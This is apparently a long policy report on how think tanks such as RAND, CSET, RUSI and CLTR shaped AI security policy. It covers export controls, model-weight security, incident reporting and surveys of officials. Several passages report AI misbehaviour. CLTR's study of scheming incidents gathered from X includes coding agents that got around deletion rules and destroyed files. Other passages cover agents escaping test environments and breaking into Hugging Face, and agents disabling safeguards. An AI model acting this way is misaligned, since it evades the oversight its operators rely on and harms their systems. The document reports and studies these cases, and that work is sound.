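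CSET has a stronger claim to have made the competition better informed. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET asked officials what data they had and what they would need to enforce the rules. A government agency told CSET that one of its explainers had settled which AI terms to use in an important document. Officials also like that CSET's research is public, because they can send colleagues a link, which they often can't do with an internal report. These examples all come from Toner, but they are modest and specific enough to be believable. Better information does not necessarily make a rivalry safer, since the supply chain research on China's weaknesses also helped American officials see where to apply pressure.

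The hardest of these questions is whether the export controls also serve safety. They could help by limiting how many developers can build the most dangerous models, or by giving American companies a lead that they could use to make their own models safe. Toner favors building up society's defenses during what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Controls that slowed the spread of advanced AI would lengthen that buffer. But the main reasons that Buchanan, Chhabra and Carnegie's other officials gave for the policy were slowing China's military progress and keeping the United States ahead, not safety.

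The controls also hurt US-China relations, although people disagree about how much. Carnegie lists them with the war in Ukraine and Pelosi's visit as causes of a deepening crisis between the two governments in 2022. Toner thinks the effect was smaller, since Chinese leaders already expected such treatment and did not retaliate much at first. Biden and Xi still met in Bali five weeks after the announcement.

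Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the controls is that they buy time, but that a country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He was thinking mainly of how quickly the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI, but the same is true of safety work. According to Wiblin, observers declared that the American lead had all but disappeared when DeepSeek released R1. In September 2025 Toner put the lead at about nine months, perhaps longer, because Chinese companies had nothing to match OpenAI's newer models and the controls made it hard for them to get enough computing power. Toner also warned that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. A successful theft could erase the remaining lead.

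## British intermediaries: RUSI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Britain has no equivalent of the FFRDC. The Ministry of Defence has its own researchers at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and British officials who want outside research usually commission one study at a time. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, and in 2024 the ministry's AI unit commissioned RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. Outside experts also advise parliamentary committees, contribute to reviews and take temporary posts in departments.

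The policy community is small enough that the same people often work with several organizations. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, commented on a 2023 paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and a 2026 report from RUSI.

British ministers can also get technical advice from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Kendall's *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech by the technology secretary, credits the institute with checking Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find unknown weaknesses in software. Think tanks therefore have less need to explain to ministers what a model can do. They have more to offer on what the law should allow, which department should be responsible and how to describe a risk so that officials will act on it.

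### RUSI's defense audience

RUSI is a charity with the King as its patron and an office on Whitehall, close to the Ministry of Defence, according to RUSI's *Generative AI Policy* (2026). Kendall gave her speech there in April 2026. She called AI the engine of economic and military power, and said pausing it would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

RUSI's program description, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*, begins with how states can gain a strategic advantage from AI, then turns to malicious use and unintended consequences. Hüsch and Buckley similarly recommended in *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* that Britain maintain its leadership in AI safety as part of its technology diplomacy. In this view, safety work is valuable partly because it gives Britain influence abroad.

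Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy who advises Parliament's Defence Committee on AI, wrote RUSI's main introduction to the subject. *UK’s AI Technologies* (Payne, 2025) covered drones, intelligence analysis and military procurement before discussing AGI near the end. Payne explained that experts disagree about what AGI is and when it might arrive, and that a sudden breakthrough could be hard to control. He warned that one country or company could monopolize AGI, or that poorly controlled systems could cause "unintended escalation in conflict scenarios."

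Defense officials have worried about escalation since the early Cold War, so they can grasp this danger immediately. But Payne's version doesn't cover a misaligned model that resists correction in peacetime. Payne did urge defense leaders to engage "far more deeply" with AGI research, which might lead them to the wider problem.

### How much access to give outside testers

RUSI's most detailed work on frontier AI is about the independent organizations that test it. The AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but developers also rely on private evaluators such as METR. Evaluators learn more when they can examine a model's inner workings instead of only asking it questions, but this deeper access makes it easier for someone to steal or damage the model.

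In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this problem with the help of 39 experts. The paper uses three levels of access from earlier research.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | Example of a security risk |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and basic documents | Someone trains an imitation on the answers |
| AL2 | Some internal data; limited retraining | Someone retrains the model to behave badly |
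| AL3 | Weights, training data and full documentation | Someone copies the model or learns how to rebuild it |

They then rated several kinds of access against seven security risks, including theft, tampering, stolen passwords and accounts left open after a test. Access to training data, for example, carries a high risk that someone will reconstruct the model's capabilities and a medium risk that someone will poison the data. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous. For each risk they listed technical, procedural and contractual protections, such as secure hardware and background checks.

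Hurel and colleagues acknowledged the danger of "model misbehaviour", which includes scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They mostly set it aside and considered only risks that people cause or make worse. This kept the project manageable and suited RUSI's cybersecurity specialists. But a test for scheming may give a model tools and a network connection, which the model could misuse without help from an intruder. AI agents escaped their test environments within months of the report's publication, so a later version should include this risk.

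Google paid for the project, and according to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, the group behind it included staff from Google and Google DeepMind. Google has an interest in how much access outsiders get to its models. The evaluators in the group had an interest too, since they want more access. The protections do not look especially favorable to developers, who are solely responsible for eight of the 21 sets of measures and share responsibility for the other 13 with evaluators. However, Hurel and colleagues did not try to define "sufficient access", the point on which a developer and an evaluator are most likely to disagree.

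### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) set out to reduce extreme risks and then looked for ways to interest the government in them. Its June 2021 report *Future Proof*, by the philosopher Toby Ord and two of the center's leaders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, argued that Britain should prepare better for such risks. Andrew Weber, a former American defense official, wrote in an endorsement that Covid-19 had given Britain a rare opportunity to do so. Another endorsement said the cost of many of the proposals would be "a rounding error in any Spending Review", the process in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets.

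The report placed AI within national risk management, the process departments use to assess possible disasters, assign responsibility and make plans. Risk management suits misalignment better than defense planning does, because it already covers hazards with no enemy behind them, such as floods and pandemics. CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute's security center jointly published a guide to AI risk for the British government, written by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023).

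Philanthropists who worry about extreme risks have paid for much of this. By mid-2022 CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a further £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors, according to Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The matching offer encourages CLTR to find other donors, but if it raised £3 million from them, Open Philanthropy would still supply £7 million of the £10 million total.

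### From incident reports to emergency powers

A 2024 CLTR proposal by Shaffer Shane called for the government to start collecting reports of harm from AI. The science and technology department would build the system, beginning with the most urgent gap and perhaps eventually collecting reports from all British regulators. Public bodies would report failures in their own AI systems, and regulators would look for harms that nobody was tracking.

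Suppose an AI therapist gives dangerous advice to patients of several clinics. Each clinic might treat its case as a one-off, but a central team that received all the reports could see that they involved the same model and warn others. Shaffer Shane compared this kind of reporting with that in aviation and medicine, and said that without it the government was "blind" to new incidents, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. CLTR's concerns went well beyond national security. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists discrimination, failures in public services, and harm from AI companions and tutors.

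*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) took a narrower approach. It would legally require incident reports, but only to help a government agency detect and counter threats to national security. A defense ministry might find that easier to accept, but it would do less for someone refused a benefit by a biased system.

The government does not appear to have adopted CLTR's plan or replied to it publicly. Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was still no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse of AI models. The closest legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before the House of Commons that month, according to POST, Parliament's science office. Under one proposed amendment, incident reports to regulators would flag any involvement of machine learning, and a cyber incident response team would then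 notify the AI Security Institute, which could look for patterns. Even the amendment would cover only the essential services and other organizations that the bill regulates.

CLTR asked for much more in September 2025. In a report on preparedness, it warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied heavily on companies' voluntary promises, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR wanted officials to be able to make companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency, TIME reported. It also wanted mandatory incident reports. Like the measures officials discussed in RAND Europe's exercises with the AI Security Institute, these powers would do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

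The government had evidently not adopted the main idea by the following year. In her speech, Kendall promised £500 million for British AI companies but did not mention emergency powers, and the institute still tested models only with their developers' consent.

### Scheming as open-source intelligence

CLTR then built a small monitoring system of its own. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared links of users' conversations with AI systems. They collected more than 183,000 of these transcripts, filtered them and scored the likely cases out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behavior. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least five.

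In some cases, coding agents got around rules against deleting files and destroyed important ones. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The total of 698 also includes behavior that falls short of scheming, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore explains at most part of the increase. Growing use of AI agents might explain much of the rest. If use tripled between October and March, incidents could be expected to triple too. The method also misses successful deception, because deceived users don't know there is anything to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggested that analysts could also look for indirect traces, such as unexplained market manipulation.

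They called their method open-source intelligence, intelligence agencies' term for collecting public information. It needs neither secret material nor a company's cooperation, and it can be fast. European law gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious AI incident, whereas an emergency team might need to know within minutes. They imagined responses ranging from a meeting with the developer to the use of emergency powers. An official can notice that reports of agents disabling safeguards have suddenly doubled without first settling whether a model truly has goals.

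The government took more interest in this research than in the earlier proposals. The AI Security Institute helped fund it, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins attributed the findings to both organizations. Paying for a prototype is much easier than giving officials power over companies, so the funding is weak evidence that ministers accept the rest of CLTR's program.

### From "safety" to "security"

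When CLTR made its first proposal, the institute was called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the defense ministry's laboratory, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

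The public announcement does not mention loss of control, the part of the institute's work that is hardest to explain as crime or terrorism. But Kyle said the same day, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic." Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

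Critics thought the change went beyond the name. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported it as a significant change of approach. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn toward military uses of AI and warned that the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

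The later record supports Kyle on loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has a chapter on the subject and includes tests of whether models can copy themselves. It also has a chapter on AI's effects on society, so the institute had not narrowed its work entirely to weapons and crime.

The AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, partly described work it was already doing. There is no public sign that RUSI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) asked for the change. American politics may have mattered more, since Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris three days before the renaming that he was not there to talk about AI safety. CLTR's language also shifted toward security. Its 2024 proposal concerned "incidents" of many kinds, including discrimination. Its September 2025 report was titled *Preparing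 for AI security incidents*, and its 2026 study borrowed a term from the intelligence agencies. CLTR may simply have been writing about different dangers, but the order of events suggests that it followed the government's language.

RUSI had used security language all along, but its commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* is one of the sharper warnings about it. The commentary cites the AI Security Institute's new name as a sign of securitization. Its main example is an American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, after which the company suspended access for everyone. The commentary accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security officials. It objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see, and that the focus on the most advanced systems distracts from basic cybersecurity.

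### An old institute and a new one

RUSI can raise an AI risk with people who already come to it for advice on wars and weapons. But those subjects limit the space it has for AI, and it usually discusses AI in terms of them. Payne wrote a few sentences on uncontrolled AGI, and Hurel and colleagues left scheming out of their main analysis. The fullest case on RUSI's website for treating loss of control as a threat in itself came from a guest, former defense secretary Des Browne. His *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* compared the danger of AI far more capable than people to that of nuclear war and called for a ban. RUSI noted that the views were Browne's own.

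CLTR has kept more of the original AI safety concern than RUSI has. It could devote a whole study to scheming because it exists to reduce extreme risks, and emergency planning gave it a way to discuss those risks without inventing an enemy. But it lacks RUSI's long relationship with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It has also had to ask for new laws and powers, which are harder for a government to grant than a meeting or a research contract.

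Each also depends on funders with a stake in the subject. RUSI has taken money from GCHQ and Google, and CLTR from donors who already believe that extreme risks deserve more attention. CLTR also works for the AI Security Institute, which has a stronger case for its own budget if CLTR finds that scheming is spreading. Nobody has shown that a funder changed either organization's findings. The more likely problem is that some research never gets funded. Google has little reason to sponsor a study of how ministers could switch off its models, and CLTR's donors have little reason to sponsor one on whether they have exaggerated the danger.

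## Tracing whether the reports change policy

British ministers do not appear to have adopted the emergency powers that CLTR proposed. When a government does what a research center recommended, it is much harder to tell whether the recommendation made a difference.

Policies are hard to trace to a single report because many people usually give the same advice. For example, the American defense act for fiscal year 2026 set up a committee of senior defense officials to plan for AI that approaches or reaches AGI. Jim Mitre of RAND had warned a Senate armed services subcommittee about AGI in March 2025, nine months before the act became law. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) points out that the committee's duties matched Apollo's advice on keeping AI systems reliable and easy to shut off, and that the Pentagon already had similar principles.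 The provision could have come from Mitre's testimony, Apollo's advice or the Pentagon's principles.

Officials also cite research selectively. They may look for a report that supports a decision they have already made, and never mention one that taught them a great deal. Secrecy makes influence even harder to trace. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex, and President Trump's 2026 replacement called for another. An analyst with a security clearance could have contributed to either without any public record.

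### Five tests of influence

The easiest test of whether a report influenced a decision is whether it came out first. RAND's January 2024 study of biological attacks, for example, could not have influenced the 2023 executive order. But coming out first is weak evidence of influence, because many reports on a subject come out before any major decision.

Matching text is better evidence when the wording is unusual. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials used a certain report. A common phrase such as "insider threats" might appear in the policy 90 percent of the time if they had used the report and 60 percent of the time if they had not. Finding it would raise the estimate only to 27 percent. A label like "SL4" might appear 30 percent of the time if they had used the report and 1 percent if they had not, so finding it would raise the estimate to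 88 percent. Google and Anthropic use that label, and it is unusual enough to show where they got it.

An investigator can compare drafts to see when a passage was added or removed. According to Lawfare, an earlier version of the 2026 defense act defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", but the final act does not define it. The investigator would have to interview the people involved to learn who removed the definition and why, and people tend to remember their own part as larger than it was.

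Staff moves from think tanks into government show how an idea could have reached an office. Former CSET researchers, for example, took White House jobs and then worked on the chip controls. But people who make these moves may have held the same views before the think tank hired them.

The hardest test is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the report. The difference is the report's counterfactual influence. If Congress had a 50 percent chance of passing a rule without a report and a 60 percent chance with it, the report added 10 percentage points, even if Congress copied every word. Nobody can observe these probabilities, so investigators look for signs of what was already under way. For instance, the weapons laboratories' own work on nuclear locks suggests that President Kennedy would have had locks to order even without Iklé.

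These tests work best when research settles a particular question. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use social science, argued in the 1970s that this is fairly rare. More often, ideas from many studies gradually change which problems officials notice and which solutions seem sensible to them. Weiss called this "enlightenment", and officials who have experienced it often cannot name a study that changed their minds. RAND's biological weapons experiment could have helped settle whether the models of 2023 needed restricting. Its report on model weights may have had a more gradual influence, if officials who never opened it now take for granted that spies want to steal weights.

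### The October 2024 memorandum

Model weight security suits these tests because RAND made specific recommendations in May 2024, and the US government has since published several documents on the subject. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. Training data and code could also count.

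Biden gave White House and intelligence officials 90 days to recommend how to watch more closely for foreign threats to American AI. Intelligence officials had 180 days to list the ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise the American AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments would consider whether a deal gave a foreign investor access to the artifacts.

Some of this resembles RAND's report, published five months earlier. RAND also argued that stealing a model can be far cheaper than training one, and its measures for SL4 included vetting investors. But the memorandum has no classes of attacker or security levels, and it does not name RAND or any other research center. Biden's list of foreign methods included investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage, which would have been familiar to anyone in counterintelligence.

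The memorandum would also have existed without the report. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that Biden's 2023 executive order had already required it. RAND staff had helped with that order, so RAND may have influenced the memorandum more through its earlier private advice than through its published report.

It is unclear how much the agencies did in response. The 90-day deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office. Biden had asked agencies to report their progress to the president, not to the public.

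### The July 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's plan told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to help leading AI developers protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others." That passage does not mention model weights. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan, mentions them in a note beside the passage, where Janet Egan of CNAS explained why weights need protection and suggested that the government might eventually have to make security mandatory. A reader of the annotated copy could easily mistake CNAS's point for the White House's.

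The plan's wording is closest to RAND's where it covers data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that these must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." RAND defined SL5 in nearly the same way, as protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. But agencies that handle secrets have worried about such attackers for decades, and the requirement applies to the government's own facilities rather than to the companies RAND was advising.

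It is also hard to credit any single adviser, because the administration received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). CNAS had submitted its own recommendations in March. Commenting on the plan's call to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, Michael Depp of CNAS wrote that "this mirrors a recommendation we submitted". But Depp had just proposed also releasing versions of those models without the talking points, so it is unclear which idea CNAS had submitted. Even if it was the one in the plan, others may have suggested it too.

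Another section of the plan drew more on AI safety research. It proposed a Defense Department program on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), control and robustness. The stated reason was that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behavior they cannot predict. AI safety researchers had wanted this work for years, mostly for other reasons.

### The defense act and the 2026 directives

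Congress came closer to RAND's approach in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and lists model weights among the things to protect. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do. Under the heading "Security levels", Congress called for the strictest requirements to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers that handle military and intelligence work. RAND's SL5 likewise calls for protection equal to that of top secret intelligence.

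However, Congress named two other models for the framework: the series of NIST publications that includes the government's catalogue of security controls, and the Pentagon's existing certification program for contractors, which already has levels. Someone who had never read RAND's report could have written much of the section from those two sources. Those sources do less to explain why Congress singled out the most capable AI systems. An earlier draft already had that emphasis. It included a partnership with companies to protect "highly capable AI systems", according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The drafters do not appear to have said publicly where the emphasis came from.

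Section 1513 has more force than the memorandum or the plan, because Congress told the department to put the requirements into its contracts. But Congress also told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section also does not cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research and never supplies to the Pentagon.

In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not contain the words "model weights". It gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, securing data centers and doing research that companies could not do alone. RAND had said that companies would probably need this kind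 of help to reach SL5. But Trump compared some of the help to what defense contractors already receive, and that precedent is a simpler explanation for it than RAND's influence.

Trump also mentioned distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the rival doesn't need them.

The memorandum also shows how a term from AI safety can change meaning. Trump required national security agencies to make sure their AI was "steerable, and controllable". In the next sentence, he told them to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or secretly changing a system that the armed forces depend on. AI safety researchers worry that nobody will be able to switch an AI off, but the immediate worry here was that a supplier could do so.

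Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of powerful models. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the order also made it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft. The order let the National Security Agency decide which models were advanced enough for the tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

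The legislative text closest to the original AI safety concern is in S.4656, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law. It would count the theft or removal of model weights as an incident, including cases in which the model itself acts autonomously. RAND's levels do not cover those autonomous cases, so that part of the bill probably has another source. A House subcommittee has also drafted an incident reporting program for the Defense Department, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*. The program resembles the reporting that MITRE and CLTR have promoted, but regulators in aviation and cybersecurity have used such programs for much longer.

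| Document | Passage | Resembles | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 memorandum | Weights are critical artifacts that foreign states want to steal | RAND's comparison of the costs of theft and training | 2023 executive order; ordinary counterintelligence |
| July 2025 plan | Agencies help developers resist hackers and insiders | RAND's measures against both | Companies and others who sent in comments |
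| July 2025 plan | Government data centers withstand the most capable states | RAND's SL5 | Existing rules for secret facilities |
| December 2025 act | Security levels for AI systems, including weights | RAND's five levels | NIST publications; Pentagon contractor certification |
| June 2026 memorandum | Staff vetting, joint research and data center security | RAND's view that SL5 would need government help | Existing support for defense contractors |

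The change of president helps show what would have happened without RAND. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, replaced Biden's memorandum and had little sympathy for the people who had advised on them. His administration still wanted to protect American AI from foreign theft, so that goal evidently does not depend on RAND or on officials close to it. RAND's more distinctive contributions, the classes of attacker and the detailed measures for each level, do not appear in either president's documents. Section 1513 is the best case for RAND's influence on the government, though the evidence for it is only moderate.

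### What national security officials believe

The slower influence that Weiss described should show up in officials' beliefs. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published by Nextgov in September, reported on a survey about humans losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had published the severity scale for loss-of-control incidents, ran the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which supported it, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

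*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported the survey's results. Of the 111 people who completed it, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, and nearly half of those had worked for the Defense Department. The median length of government service was ten years.

Among those who answered the question, 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, so respondents agreed that the risk was serious but disagreed about its size. They may also have had different events in mind, from one escaped agent to a worldwide disaster. Only a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.

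Respondents still thought about AI largely in terms of adversaries. When they ranked the main threats, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39 percent included people gradually giving up decisions to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents also worried that officials depend on the AI industry for expertise, which could let companies shape the rules that apply to them.

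The survey is a poor guide to how common these beliefs are among officials. The team recruited people through professional contacts, asked them to suggest others and offered $150 for completing the survey. About two-thirds of the 350 people invited did not complete it. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave at least a 10 percent chance. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 28 to 96 percent, depending on how the others would have answered.

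Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledged that people who consider AI important may be overrepresented in their survey. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which is not typical of officials. Brandt and Segal's separate survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, also found that specialists thought nobody was prepared to govern future AI. But its respondents were foreign policy experts, who are often not officials and belong to many of the same circles as the first survey's respondents.

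The survey also can't show where the beliefs came from, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out to describe opinions rather than explain them, and they questioned people only once. Respondents could have picked up their views from RAND, from AI companies, from the news or from using AI at work. Some may have gone into AI policy because they were already worried. The survey team also drew on findings from crisis exercises to write the questions, so some of the ideas it asked about may have come from the research whose influence one would want to measure.

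The team collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, so the disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic made later that month did not cause the alarm. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape from a test on July 21, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30.

Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether their views were changing. Researchers could test whether a center's work was responsible by briefing a randomly chosen half of a group of officials, then surveying the whole group before briefing the rest.

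### How the cases compare

The table below rates the public evidence that each center's work contributed to a change. "Strong" means documents or detailed accounts connect the work, or people who did it, to the change. "Moderate" means several signs point to a contribution but another explanation remains plausible. "Weak" means the evidence is little more than a resemblance or convenient timing, and "none" means no public evidence has turned up. A dash means the category does not apply. The ratings cover only influence, so a harmful or short-lived policy can still get a high rating.

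RAND's security levels and MITRE's ATLAS have the highest ratings for influence on companies, because people who adopt a distinctive label or format make its source easy to trace. Spending is the hardest to trace, since budgets rarely record which report prompted a purchase. CLTR's spending rating is based on the AI Security Institute's support for CLTR's study of scheming, not on any money for its larger proposals. MITRE's spending rating is based on payments by companies.

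The two best-documented effects on government policy, counterforce and the chip controls, involved people with direct access to decision-makers. RAND also had access when Biden's staff were writing the 2023 order, but its drafts remain private, so the evidence that RAND influenced the order is only moderate.

| Case | Adoption by companies | Wording in policy | Spending | Actual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
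| RAND: bombers that survive a first strike | — | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| RAND: locks on nuclear weapons | — | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| RAND: nuclear stability and the ABM Treaty | — | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| RAND: counterforce | — | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| RAND: security levels for model weights | Strong | Moderate for the 2025 act; weak for White House documents | None | Moderate |
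| RAND: 2023 executive order | None | Moderate | None | Weak |
| RAND and CNAS: papers on AGI and loss of control | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| RAND: AGI crisis exercises | None | None | None | None |
| MITRE: ATLAS | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| IDA: methods for testing weapons and AI | — | Moderate | Strong until the 2025 cuts | Moderate |
| CSET: chip and equipment controls | — | Strong for former staff; weak for published papers | None | Moderate |
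| RUSI: secure access for outside testers | None | None | None | None |
| CLTR: incident reporting and emergency powers | None | None | Moderate | None |

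## Whether to fund established centers or independent AI safety organizations

A donor who wants governments to prepare for advanced AI can fund a center that officials already trust, such as RAND, or a newer organization that works only on AI. The newer organizations include METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The spread of RAND's security levels suggests that a RAND report can have wide influence. But the value of another grant depends on what each organization would do without it.

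### What the money buys

An established center offers a name that officials recognize, staff with security clearances and colleagues who review drafts before publication. But a donor also helps pay for the center's overhead. RAND spent $112.8 million on management, administration and fundraising in fiscal 2025, about 21 percent of its expenses. Review takes time, and other clients compete for the best analysts. A sponsor's priorities can affect even work that a donor pays for, because an analyst who hopes for a future Pentagon project has a reason to avoid displeasing the Pentagon.

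A newer organization can choose its own subject and publish when it is ready. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Why donate?* calls this result central to forecasts of when AI will transform society. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the danger that misaligned agents inside AI companies could start operating without permission. RAND's security levels don't cover most of that danger, and MITRE's catalogue has no category that fits it well.

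IAPS works more on policy. It says that in 2025 it had more than 40 media features, hired 10 people and chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. These figures show that IAPS is busy and that many people want to do this work, but not whether its work changed anything officials did.

The figures for METR below come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filing.

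| | RAND, fiscal 2025 | METR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $555.7 million | $13.6 million |
| Spending | $544.4 million | $8.2 million |
| Main source of money | Federal agencies (92% of US contract and grant revenue) | Contributions (99.7% of revenue) |
| Net assets | $511.9 million | $5.4 million |
| Spending those assets would cover | About 11 months | About 8 months |

RAND spends the equivalent of METR's 2024 budget in less than six days. Most of RAND's spending pays for work unrelated to AI, so nobody outside RAND can calculate what one of its AI reports costs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, is closer to METR's size, with a budget that LawAI (2026) put at roughly $10 million a year.

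Small organizations have a reputation for depending on a few donors, and IAPS fits it fairly well. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records a single Open Philanthropy grant of $11.5 million over two years for general support. According to Longterm Wiki, IAPS says that its other funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, allied governments and individuals, and that its own team has editorial control.

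METR fits that description less well because its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. RAND is large but relies heavily on the US government. Donors have also restricted the use of about half of its reserves, so they offer less protection than their size suggests.

METR's freedom to criticize AI companies has a different limit. METR takes no money from them, but they give it access to their models and large amounts of free use. A company that disliked a METR report could reduce both. RAND would lose much less if an AI company stopped cooperating, because most of RAND's work does not depend on AI companies.

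### What funders have said about their choices

Open Philanthropy explained its early approach in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It thought few people working on AI governance shared its focus on "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society on a very large scale, so it paid to train more people who did. It separately funded better advice to governments through CSET and the Wilson Center, an established Washington research institute.

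According to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*, Open Philanthropy hoped the center's AI policy seminars would "identify and empower influential experts", which it called a key part of its strategy. It gave similar reasons for backing RAND, where it stressed Jason Matheny's record. In both cases, Open Philanthropy seems to have cared more about finding people it trusted in places where officials would listen to them than about the institution's own research program.

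Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has more recently argued for building new organizations. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said that governments will not move as fast as philanthropy and that companies should not regulate themselves. Smith asked about organizations like Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger answered that they "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy, and that regulators could later hire the kind of people who work there.

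Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, more than all of Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts to RAND combined. But the funder has not settled on one kind of recipient. Its *Request for Proposals*, with a January 2026 deadline, was open to AI governance proposals from individuals and organizations anywhere in the world. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have publicly compared what its money achieved at RAND and at the newer groups.

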